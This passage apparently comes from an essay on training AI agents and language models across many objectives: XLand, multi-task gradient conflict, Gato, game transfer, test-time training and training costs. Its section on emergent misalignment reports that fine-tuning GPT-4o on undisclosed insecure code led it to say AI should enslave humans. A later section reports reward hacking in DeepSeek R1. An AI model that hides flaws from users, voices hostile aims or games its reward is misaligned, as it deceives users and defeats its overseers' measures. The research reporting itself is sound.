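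In one experiment on 500 simple tasks, the agent's goal changed a third of the way through an extended episode, while the environment stayed the same. The agent did almost as well as one that started afresh with the second goal, although its goal had never changed mid-episode in training. Practice with many separate goals was apparently enough in XLand, whereas *AI and Wargaming* had predicted that such switches would be hard without specific practice.

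The network's design probably helped. Its memory processes what the agent sees without any information about the goal, which enters at a later stage, so what the agent remembers can also serve the new goal. Within XLand, this comes close to orthogonality at runtime without replanning from scratch at every step.

The agent failed at some tasks that people designed. When it had to cross a chasm, it fell in and couldn't get out; its training worlds had never contained inescapable areas. It could sometimes build one ramp but not several in sequence. When another player was following it, it also failed to lead that player onto a particular floor.

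Brief further training on a selection of hand-made tasks nearly doubled the agent's score. The researchers trained the agent for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes and equaled 0.05% of the 200 billion steps it had already completed. They also trained a new agent for 100 million steps on the same tasks. Scores were measured against a generous upper limit, a reward at every step. The new agent reached 9%, the original agent reached 39% without further training, and the further-trained agent reached 77%. The further-trained agent also learned to lead the follower to the right floor.

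### AdA and hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that change the environment. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. The game can hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment. The paper's agent, AdA, attempts each task several times and adapts in memory, as RL² agents do.

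Three components made this work:

- **Memory.** A transformer let AdA look back over about 1,800 steps. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt, but adding a way to look up earlier moments recovered most of the difference.
- **Curriculum.** AdA trained on an archive of 1,000 tasks and kept replacing the least useful ones. A task scored highly if AdA's estimates of future reward were still inaccurate on its last attempt.
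- **Distillation.** A smaller network trained first, and AdA learned partly by imitating it for the first 4 billion steps. Without this teacher, the largest network did much worse than a small one.

With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 unseen test tasks. The researchers also compared it with 100 people, who practised on 23 tasks before being tested on 30 others. Median scores for AdA and the people rose at a similar rate over the first few attempts, though the people reported lag, so their scores may understate their skill. People could solve a task that required using one object to push another, but AdA could not. Such tasks are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA probably failed more because it lacked practice than because the goal was difficult.

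AdA is weaker evidence about new objectives than its number of tasks suggests. Each goal is a single predicate or its negation, so with four relations and 13 things to apply them to (12 kinds of object and the player), there are at most 1,352 goals. Most of the variety is in the layouts and hidden rules, which are part of the environment.

Larger networks adapted better after the same number of training steps. But with equal computation, the best network had about 57 million transformer parameters, while the largest had 265 million.

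A wider range of tasks also helped. Bauer and colleagues compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games), and agents trained on the larger pool scored higher. The published settings suggest that each agent had time for only about 1.3 million tasks, less than 1% of even the smaller pool, so the number of combinations can't explain the gain. A likelier reason is that agents saw each world about 320 times with the smaller pool and only about 25 times with the larger one.

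### Open versions and language-model agents

XLand takes a lot of computing power to run, so other researchers built lighter versions. XLand-MiniGrid, which Alexander Nikulin and colleagues released in 2023, moves AdA's combination of goals and hidden rules to a two-dimensional grid and can run millions of steps a second. Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues released in 2024, generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics problems. Their agent solved some unseen problems immediately and, after further training, some that agents trained from scratch never solved. But the goal in Kinetix is always to bring a green shape into contact with a blue one without touching anything red, so it tests how well skill at one objective carries over to new environments.

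Recent work generates environments for language-model agents. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 everyday scenarios written as code and backed by databases, which allows automatic checks of whether an agent has finished a task. Agents trained only in these scenarios transferred well to three benchmarks. *RLVE* (2025) found that adding training environments improved four models' performance in 50 held-out environments. Because even one environment could generate unlimited problems, the gain came from variety and not just from more data. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), 20,000 generated problems from four environments improved a model's mathematics more than 25,000 real programming problems did.

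It is unclear how quickly the benefit of extra environments shrinks. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 environments and reported diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if each environment helped equally.

Generation still takes some human work. *AutoEnv* (2025) tried to build environments from 100 themes, and 65% passed every check. The success rate was 60% for themes that came straight from a language model and 80% for themes people had reviewed.

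These experiments mostly change the environment and the objective together. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of "environment scaling" for three different things: more attempts at a fixed benchmark, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules. It notes that language agents often fail when the rules change, so success on more tasks under familiar rules doesn't show that an agent can handle new rules.

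### The fixed cost per task

The published figures are enough to roughly estimate the one-time training compute. The XLand agents ran at about 50,000 steps a second on eight third-generation TPUs, and AdA and its teacher used 64 of these TPUs for about five weeks. The task count for AdA is an estimate that includes repeats and assumes trials of average length.

| | One final XLand agent | AdA and its teacher |
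|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 billion | 125 billion |
| Equivalent time at normal playing speed (years) | 850 | 530 |
| Computation (TPU-hours) | 8,900 | 54,000 |
| Tasks practised | 3.4 million | about 22 million |
| Computation per task (TPU-seconds) | 9 | 9 |

Nine seconds per task is tiny compared with the 45,000 TPU-hours AlphaZero used to learn chess, but XLand tasks are far simpler and AlphaZero reached a much higher level of skill.

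The figure for one XLand agent excludes the rest of its population and the earlier generations. If all five generations had eight agents that trained for equally long, which is a guess, the total would be about 356,000 TPU-hours. At $5,000 a month for eight TPUs, which is an outside guess, training would cost roughly $300,000 for XLand and $46,000 for AdA. Neither cost includes salaries or failed experiments.

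Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much training it saves later. The 30 minutes of further training took about 4.4 TPU-hours per task. Nobody knows how long training from scratch would have taken to reach the same scores. If it took ten times as long, the shared training would break even after about 220 tasks, using the figure for one agent, or about 8,900, using the guess for the whole project.

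### What "held-out" means

The XLand test is better evidence than a few benchmarks that researchers picked, because its tasks came from a defined collection. The agent scored in all of the roughly 1,600 pairings of world and game where scoring was possible. We can therefore be 95% confident that it would fail completely in less than about 0.2% of such tasks that the same process generates.

That confidence doesn't extend to goals outside the collection. Stooke and colleagues kept the test games out of training, along with any game that differed from them only in its colours. But the test games used the same 212 predicates as the training games, and generating more combinations of those predicates would not add new ones. An agent that has practised holding a purple cube and standing near a yellow sphere already has most of what it needs to do both at once.

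Many simple objectives can't be XLand goals. The reward depends only on which predicates are true at that moment, so no goal can require the agent to line up objects by size, visit a sphere three times or carry a cube slowly. The 2021 agent has no input that could express such a goal, and it doesn't observe its reward, so it couldn't discover the goal by trial and error. AdA does observe its reward and might discover some such goals, but its training never included any.

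A harder test would leave one relation, such as seeing, out of training and measure how much more training the agent needs to learn goals that use it. Repeating this with each relation would show whether the amount of relearning depends on the kind of goal. XLand's colours could serve as a check, because holding a yellow sphere should be exactly as hard as holding a purple one.

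## Experiments with one network trained on many objectives

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. If one network could learn many objectives as well as separate networks do, it could switch between them without retraining. Agents trained on generated tasks come close to this, but all their goals combine the same few predicates. The experiments below train one network on objectives that people designed separately, such as different video games. If this fails, people could still train one network per objective, but sharing would save less retraining.

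### Gradients that point apart

When a network is trained on several objectives at once, each training step usually subtracts a small multiple of the sum of their gradients from the shared weights. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step down one objective's gradient then harms the other objective.

Suppose a network has two weights, *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1. Objective A has the loss 10*x*² and objective B has the loss *y* − *x*. Their gradients are (10, 0) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is −10, so they conflict. Subtracting 0.1 times the sum of the gradients, (9, 1), moves the weights to (−0.4, 0.9). The loss for A falls from 2.5 to 1.6, but the loss for B rises from 0.5 to 1.3.

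Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, propose a correction called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other:

*g*′_A = *g*_A − (*g*_A · *g*_B / |*g*_B|²) *g*_B,

and likewise for B. In the example, the gradients become (5, 5) and (0, 1). A step of the same size along their sum moves the weights to (0, 0.4), where the loss is 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so both objectives improve.

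Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does the most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. Both conditions hold in the example, where A's gradient is seven times as long as B's and the ordinary step overshoots the best value of *x*. With half the step size, ordinary training would reach a lower total loss than PCGrad (0.925 against 1.075), though B would still get worse.

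Even in theory, training with PCGrad can stop short of the best compromise, because nothing remains after the projection if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that the proof of convergence covers only two tasks. With more tasks, PCGrad works well only if it makes the projections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

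PCGrad worked well on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button. Yu and colleagues found that one network trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half of the skills in both a set of 10 tasks and a set of 50. With PCGrad, one network learned all 10 tasks and about 70% of the 50. Separate networks eventually did equally well but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Sharing a network therefore reduced the number of samples needed once PCGrad had reduced the interference between tasks.

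Gradient conflict does not fully explain interference. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained language models in several domains and measured how much an update for one domain damaged performance in another. The two gradients agreed in 9 of 16 trials, yet some of those still showed substantial damage. The damage was more closely related to how far one update undid the previous update's effect on the model's outputs, though that correlation was only 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

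### Rewards on different scales

Objectives can also interfere because some give larger rewards. In many learning algorithms, the size of an update is proportional to the return, which is the total discounted reward. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on 57 Atari games. Its average return rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling. If the agent does 10% better than expected in both games, the update to the shared weights is proportional to 250 for Crazy Climber and 1.5 for Bowling. Researchers often limit every reward to between −1 and 1, but this changes the objective, because the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly.

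PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game. The network learns a normalised value *n*, and its actual estimate is σ*n* + μ. The update to the policy is proportional to

(*G* − μ)/σ − *n*,

where *G* is the return, so each game has a similar influence. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer to keep the estimates the same. For example, if μ = 10, σ = 5 and *n* = 2, the estimate is 20. If μ then rises to 15 and σ to 10, the adjusted layer gives *n* = 0.5, and the estimate is still 20.

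PopArt raised the network's median score from 59.7% to 110.7% of a human player's when rewards were clipped to a fixed range, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with the games' original rewards. Much of the interference with the original rewards therefore came from differences in reward scale rather than incompatibility between the games.

Multiplying a game's points by 100 doesn't make the game any harder, but the game would then dominate the training of an ordinary shared network, which would learn less about the other games. Like MuZero's trouble with Montezuma's Revenge, this problem comes from the learning algorithm, not the goal.

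Hessel and colleagues note that their agent used the same number of frames as 57 separate DQN agents combined, about 11.4 billion, and performed better. But they count the frames for only one of the 24 copies they trained in parallel to tune the settings. If every copy used as many, the total was about 274 billion. DQN was also an old algorithm by then, so beating it doesn't show that sharing one network across objectives has no drawbacks.

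### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Joint training keeps returning to every objective. When a network instead learns objectives one after another, later updates can overwrite what it learned earlier. One defence stores gradient directions *G*′ from past tasks and removes them from each new gradient *G*:

new *G* = *G* − Σ (*G* · *G*′ / *G*′ · *G*′) *G*′.

Unlike PCGrad, this removes a past direction even when the new gradient has a positive component along it. It also leaves fewer directions for learning each further task. In the two-weight example, protecting the gradients of both A and B would leave none for a third objective.

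Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FOGO*, replace the growing store of directions with a compact summary. They also found forgetting within ordinary training. When 5 of 10 image classes had a tenth of their usual examples, early updates favoured the common classes and increased the loss on the rare ones.

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks learned new ones less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. They prevented this by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. Loss of plasticity raises the cost *c* of each new objective only when someone keeps training the same network. Starting again from random weights avoids it, but the network then has to relearn everything.

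### Generalists and specialists

In 2022, two groups trained large transformers on many control tasks by imitation. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.18 billion weights that was trained on 604 tasks, as well as text and images. On the simulated tasks, Gato learned to predict the actions of specialist agents that had already learned them. It reached more than half the specialist's score on over 450 tasks.

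Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven the specialists it imitated also scored below the human average. Interference and less practice may each explain some of the difference, since Atari games made up only about a tenth of Gato's training examples.

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on records of DQN agents learning 41 Atari games. The records included clumsy early play, so to avoid imitating it, the network first predicted a high but plausible score and then picked an action to match it. Averaged over the middle half of its scores, the network reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the play in the records. Specialists trained on single games did better. Lee and colleagues evaluated only one training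 run, so chance could have affected the result.

The Meta-World results suggest that interference makes it hard for one network to learn many skills together, rather than preventing it from holding them all. With ordinary joint reinforcement learning, a network learned fewer than half of the 50 skills. Reed and colleagues instead trained separate experts on the same number of tasks, then trained one network of 79 million weights to imitate them. That network succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. The two experiments used different networks and training methods, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

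*SEAgent* (2025) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate computer programs. An agent trained directly on several programs did worse than specialists trained on one program each. But a model that first learned to imitate the specialists and was then trained further beat them. This method produces a single capable network, but it saves little relearning because it still requires training a specialist for each objective.

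Shared training can make a later change of objective much easier. All of Gato's earlier block-stacking data showed a robot putting a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then changed the task to putting a blue block on a green one, using block shapes missing from that data. They recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes and added some simulated ones. After further training, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on demonstrations of the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

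Pretraining on other tasks doesn't always help. Gato's designers also withheld the Atari game Boxing from training, and a network with random weights then learned it better than any pretrained version. They suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. But when Lee and colleagues withheld five games, networks pretrained on the other 41 outperformed one trained from scratch, given 1% of the usual data for each new game.

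### Larger networks and fair comparisons

A larger network has more room to keep objectives apart. Gato's average score rose as its designers enlarged it from 79 million weights to 364 million and then 1.18 billion, with the same amount of training data. Lee and colleagues found a similar improvement between 10 million and 200 million weights. But when they used CQL, a method that corrects each value estimate towards later ones, larger networks did no better on the training games and much worse on new games.

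These results don't show that size reduces interference, because larger specialists would probably perform better too. Testing this directly would require training specialists and generalists at every size and checking whether the performance gap between them narrows as size increases.

It is also hard to give the generalist and the specialists equal resources. Suppose ten specialists each have 100 million weights and practise for 1 billion steps. A generalist with 100 million weights and 10 billion steps has the same total experience but only a tenth of the total weights. If we give it 1 billion weights, each decision takes roughly ten times as much computation as a specialist's. To find out whether objectives interfere, researchers should keep network size and practice per objective the same. To compare how much computation each approach needs, they should count all of it, including tuning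 and the training of any specialists that the generalist imitated.

Averages can hide the losers as well. A median of 110.7% over 57 games is compatible with terrible play in 28 of them.

### Conflict between domains in language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they use reinforcement learning after pretraining. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares specialist models with a jointly trained one, all based on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. They all began with the same supervised training. Each specialist then trained for 400 steps in one domain, while the joint model trained for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five domains. The table gives the average benchmark score in each domain.

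| Domain | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| Coding | 54.0 | 61.9 | 59.9 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| Following instructions | 59.0 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| Using tools | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The joint model did better in every domain except coding, and it took 58.3% as many GPU-hours as training the five specialists and combining them into one model. When each specialist trained for only 200 steps, to make the computation similar, joint training led by an average of 4.15 points. The domains probably share many skills, since training only on following instructions raised the score on one mathematics contest from 56 to 68.

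Two other experiments with models of this size found more conflict. Lin and colleagues report that joint training did clearly worse than specialists in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in code. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a model that trained first on following instructions, then on chat and finally on mathematics. Its instruction score rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the first stage but was 36.7 after the last, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. The disagreement is hard to explain because the experiments used different data and starting models. Chat may be part of the reason, because both experiments that found more conflict included it and *To Mix or To Merge* did not use it as a domain for reinforcement learning.

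### Starting from another game's weights

A network can also learn one objective and then continue training on another. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained networks by self-play for 20 hours on one game, then moved the weights to a second game and trained for another 20 hours. They tested each one against a network trained for 20 hours on the second game alone.

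The objective of Hex can be changed without changing the other rules. Players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect two opposite sides of the board wins. In misère Hex, whoever makes the connection loses. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections.

| First game | Second game | Wins before further training | Wins after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
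| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 6% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 19×19 | 100% | 100% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |

In misère Hex, the player who connects their two sides loses, so a network trained on ordinary Hex is initially useless. But after further training, the weights from 11×11 Hex gave an excellent result. The network had presumably learned to recognise connections and then had to learn to avoid them. The weights from misère Hex gave no such advantage in ordinary Hex.

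Diagonal Hex often produced negative transfer, meaning the earlier training made the final result worse. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting may differ too much. Ties are also common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, which could distort the network's estimates of who will win. Adapting an old network can therefore take more training than starting afresh. Anyone who notices this can discard the old weights, losing at most the time spent on the failed attempt.

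A simpler explanation for the successful transfers to larger boards is that networks complete more training in 20 hours on a small board, because games are shorter and each calculation takes less time.

The transferred networks had 40 hours of training in total, while their opponents had only 20. If the first network already exists, this comparison fairly measures the extra training needed for the second objective. But it can't show that the network learned anything from the first game that it wouldn't have learned from another 20 hours on the second.

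Network size also affected the results. A network moved from Squava to Connect6, another line-making game, won 94% of its games, but it was about a quarter larger than its opponent. When Soemers and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of equal size, it won only 41%. A network moved to Connect6 from Gomoku, also a line-making game, was the same size as its opponent in both experiments and won 95% of its games in the first and 93% in the second.

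## Deployed language models: prompting, further training and training on a single problem

Developers pay most of a language model's cost before anyone gives it a particular job. During pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of words of text and gains skills that are useful for a huge range of later objectives. A user can then state an objective in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. If that isn't enough, a developer can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of the new task, or run reinforcement learning on a whole domain such as mathematics. Researchers have also begun to train a model on the single problem it has to solve.

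### Prompting and training with the same examples

Prompting comes close to orthogonality at runtime, because one network can translate a poem and then look for bugs in a program without retraining. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) tests what training adds to prompting with the same examples, using a Llama model of 8 billion weights on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks. The model averaged 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten solved examples in the prompt, and 57.8% when it was also trained briefly on those ten examples.

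The benefit of training varied a lot between tasks. Training raised the score by at least 5 percentage points over prompting in 9 of the 27 tasks and lowered it by at least 2 points in 2. Scores rose greatly on matching brackets but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that training helps most when a task follows a clear pattern and least when it needs step-by-step calculation, but they regard the question as open.

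A prompted model resembles Yudkowsky's hired agent. It works on an objective because earlier training taught it to follow instructions, and it switches to another when the instructions change. Prompting therefore shows that the same skills can serve many objectives, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to make one of those objectives the model's own goal.

### How little data can shift a model's apparent aims

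In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the model gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

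Six thousand examples is very little data. If they averaged 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 3 million tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about 5 million times that many.

The effect on the models' capabilities is less clear. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and stayed coherent in over 99% of their answers, so the training had not just broken them. But coherent answers don't show that a model could pursue a harmful aim through a long task as well as the original model could pursue a helpful one. A model that is hostile in one answer out of five also doesn't have a stable new goal.

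The shift is hard to confine to one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards, so the earlier training had partly determined where the aims would shift. They also tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

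It should be possible to train a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise kind. If that takes more training than producing a generally hostile model, the kind model has a surcharge *e*, at least when training starts from a model pretrained on human writing. The likely reason is that human writing links insecure code with hostility, so a small change to the weights affects both. A network pretrained on different text might not have this link, so the surcharge would be only weak evidence against the strong thesis. It matters more for forecasts, because companies start from models pretrained on human writing.

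### What reinforcement learning adds to the bill

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for the training of R1, a reasoning model that it built on V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained a version called R1-Zero on 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same processors, and preparing its training examples took another 5,000 processor-hours, for a total of about 147,000. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining V3 took 2.66 million processor-hours, so the additional training took about 5.5% as much processor time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

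These figures leave out salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model. The share has grown since. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 puts the budget for training after pretraining at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as pretraining-scale. Developers used the extra computation to make models more skilled, so reaching a given level of skill does not necessarily take more computation than before.

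The break-even formula for shared training isn't much use here, because it requires *R*, the amount of training needed to learn one objective from scratch. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded answers that matched a known solution, code that ran correctly and the right format. A network with random weights would produce strings of random tokens and almost never earn a reward for solving a problem, so it would have nothing to learn from. MuZero had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, as well as reducing the amount of reinforcement learning needed on mathematics.

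### Test-time training on ARC

Test-time training changes a model's weights for the particular problem it has been given. Akyürek and colleagues studied it mainly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so skill at one doesn't carry over directly to the next. The method works as follows:

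1. Hide the answer in one of the solved pairs and use the other pairs as examples. A puzzle with three pairs gives three practice puzzles.
2. Make more practice puzzles by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids and changing the order of the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the practice puzzles while the original weights stay fixed.
4. Answer the real puzzle several times in rotated and flipped versions, undo the rotations and flips, and submit the two most common answers. (ARC allows two attempts.)
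5. Train a new adapter for the next puzzle.

With the 8-billion-weight model, this raised accuracy on ARC's public evaluation set from 18.3% to 47.1%, though part of the gain came from the voting in step 4. Combining it with another team's model and program-writing system brought accuracy to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. A similar combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles.

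The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a model with 1 billion weights and 80 of the puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the answers in the examples | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each pair learned separately, without the others as examples | 18 |
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured practice puzzles | 13 |

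The last row shows how much the retraining relied on human knowledge. Someone had to know that rotating every grid in an ARC puzzle gives another valid puzzle, and without that knowledge the method solves fewer than half as many puzzles. BIG-Bench Hard has no such symmetry, which may be one reason the gain there was smaller.

Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 processor, or 7 minutes per puzzle. At $2 an hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for an H800, that is about 24 cents per puzzle. This excludes the cost of fine-tuning the model beforehand on artificial puzzles, some of them generated by 6,426 programs that GPT-4 models had written. That fine-tuning is a fixed cost, and it is useful only for puzzles of this kind.

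Other teams had similar success. The ARC entry in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) improved about threefold on the competition's private puzzles with test-time training. The competition's report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), predicted that this would be the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their pretraining. But in the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8%, well above every system with test-time training. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on ARC's public training puzzles, so the score doesn't reflect general skill alone. It still suggests that more training beforehand can replace much of the training on each puzzle.

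### AlphaProof and easier versions of the problem

Unlike an ARC puzzle, a hard mathematical problem doesn't come with solved examples. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check provides an exact reward, but if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is the same and the system learns nothing.

AlphaProof gets around this by training on variants. A language model first writes a set of related, easier problems. AlphaProof then tries to prove them, learns from the proofs that Lean accepts, and uses what it learned on the original. Rute (2024), in a forum for Lean users, gives examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. A proof for even numbers may contain a step that also works for odd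 ones, and training makes the network more likely to try that step again.

Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. The announcement doesn't specify how much hardware they used over the three days, so we can't compare their compute with R1's.

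The variants serve the same purpose as the intermediate items rewarded in Minecraft, but a language model writes them, so no one has to work out the stages for each new problem. This approach depends on the objective having easier versions whose solutions help with the original, and on a checker that works for all of them.

### Learning from votes and from a problem's own score

A method called TTRL, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model without a checker. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose five of ten attempts give 12, three give 15 and two give other numbers. The five that gave 12 earn a reward. If the right answer was 15, training reinforces a mistake.

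TTRL more than doubled a small Qwen model's score on a set of contest problems. But Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics, so some of the gain may have come from bringing out skills the model already had. TTRL's majority vote also requires answers that can match exactly, so it can't choose among ten essays on the same question, which will all be different.

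TTT-Discover trains a model on one problem to find a better solution than any found before. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts, a program scored them, and training adjusted an adapter. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

Since only the best solution counts, the method doesn't try to raise the average score. It gives an attempt with reward *R* the weight

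*w* = *e*^(β*R*) / (the average of *e*^(β*R*) over the attempts),

and makes the attempt more likely if *w* is above 1 and less likely if it is below. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training would subtract the average reward and push them by −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the values of *w* − 1 are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the middling attempt and favours the best one more strongly. The program adjusts β as it goes. It also stores earlier solutions and starts new attempts from the promising ones.

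One of the test problems was to make a piece of code run as fast as possible on a graphics processor. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds. The table gives the best times, in microseconds, with and without training and with and without reusing earlier solutions.

| | No reuse | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing, and reuse alone was still slower than the best human entry, but the two together beat it. The training objective mattered too, since ordinary training with reuse reached only 1,986. These appear to be single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the result fits AlphaZero, where the learned policy and the search depended on each other.

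Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for every problem they attempted, and they set new records on almost all of them, including Paul Erdős's long-standing problem about overlapping sets. They used the same main settings for mathematics, programming and biology. For a new objective within those domains, people mostly had to describe the problem and write a program that scores solutions and rejects invalid ones.

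### From two cents to millions of dollars

These methods differ enormously in cost. The figure in the first row of the table is the $500 cost of a TTT-Discover run divided by its 25,600 attempts. This slightly overstates the price of a prompt because the $500 includes training.

| Stage | Example | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prompted attempt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 cents |
| Fine-tuning on one puzzle | ARC | 24 cents |
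| Reinforcement learning on one problem | TTT-Discover | $500 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 |
| Pretraining | DeepSeek-V3 | $5.3 million |

Each stage relies on the more expensive training that came before it. R1's reinforcement learning was a retraining cost for DeepSeek, but it is part of the fixed cost for anyone who now prompts R1 with a new mathematical question. For the price of R1's additional training, someone could run TTT-Discover on about 590 problems. That would make sense only if each solution were worth $500, because each run is meant to solve one problem rather than to improve the model for later ones.

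### Objectives that are hard to score

These prices apply to objectives that come with solved examples or a usable score. TTT-Discover can't yet handle problems where a solution only passes or fails, because it needs scores that show which failures came closest. DeepSeek had exact rewards for mathematics and code, but for general helpfulness it used a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek observed reward hacking, in which the language model learned to give answers that the reward model rated highly but that didn't match what people wanted. The language model's complex reasoning could get worse at the same time. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek introduced these learned rewards only in the last stage of R1's training, after exact rewards had established the model's reasoning.

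Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In one of their examples, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. In METR's tests, models also failed to design useful evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article adds that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

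Models used inside companies may show the gap too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. But real work is messier than a benchmark in many ways besides scoring.

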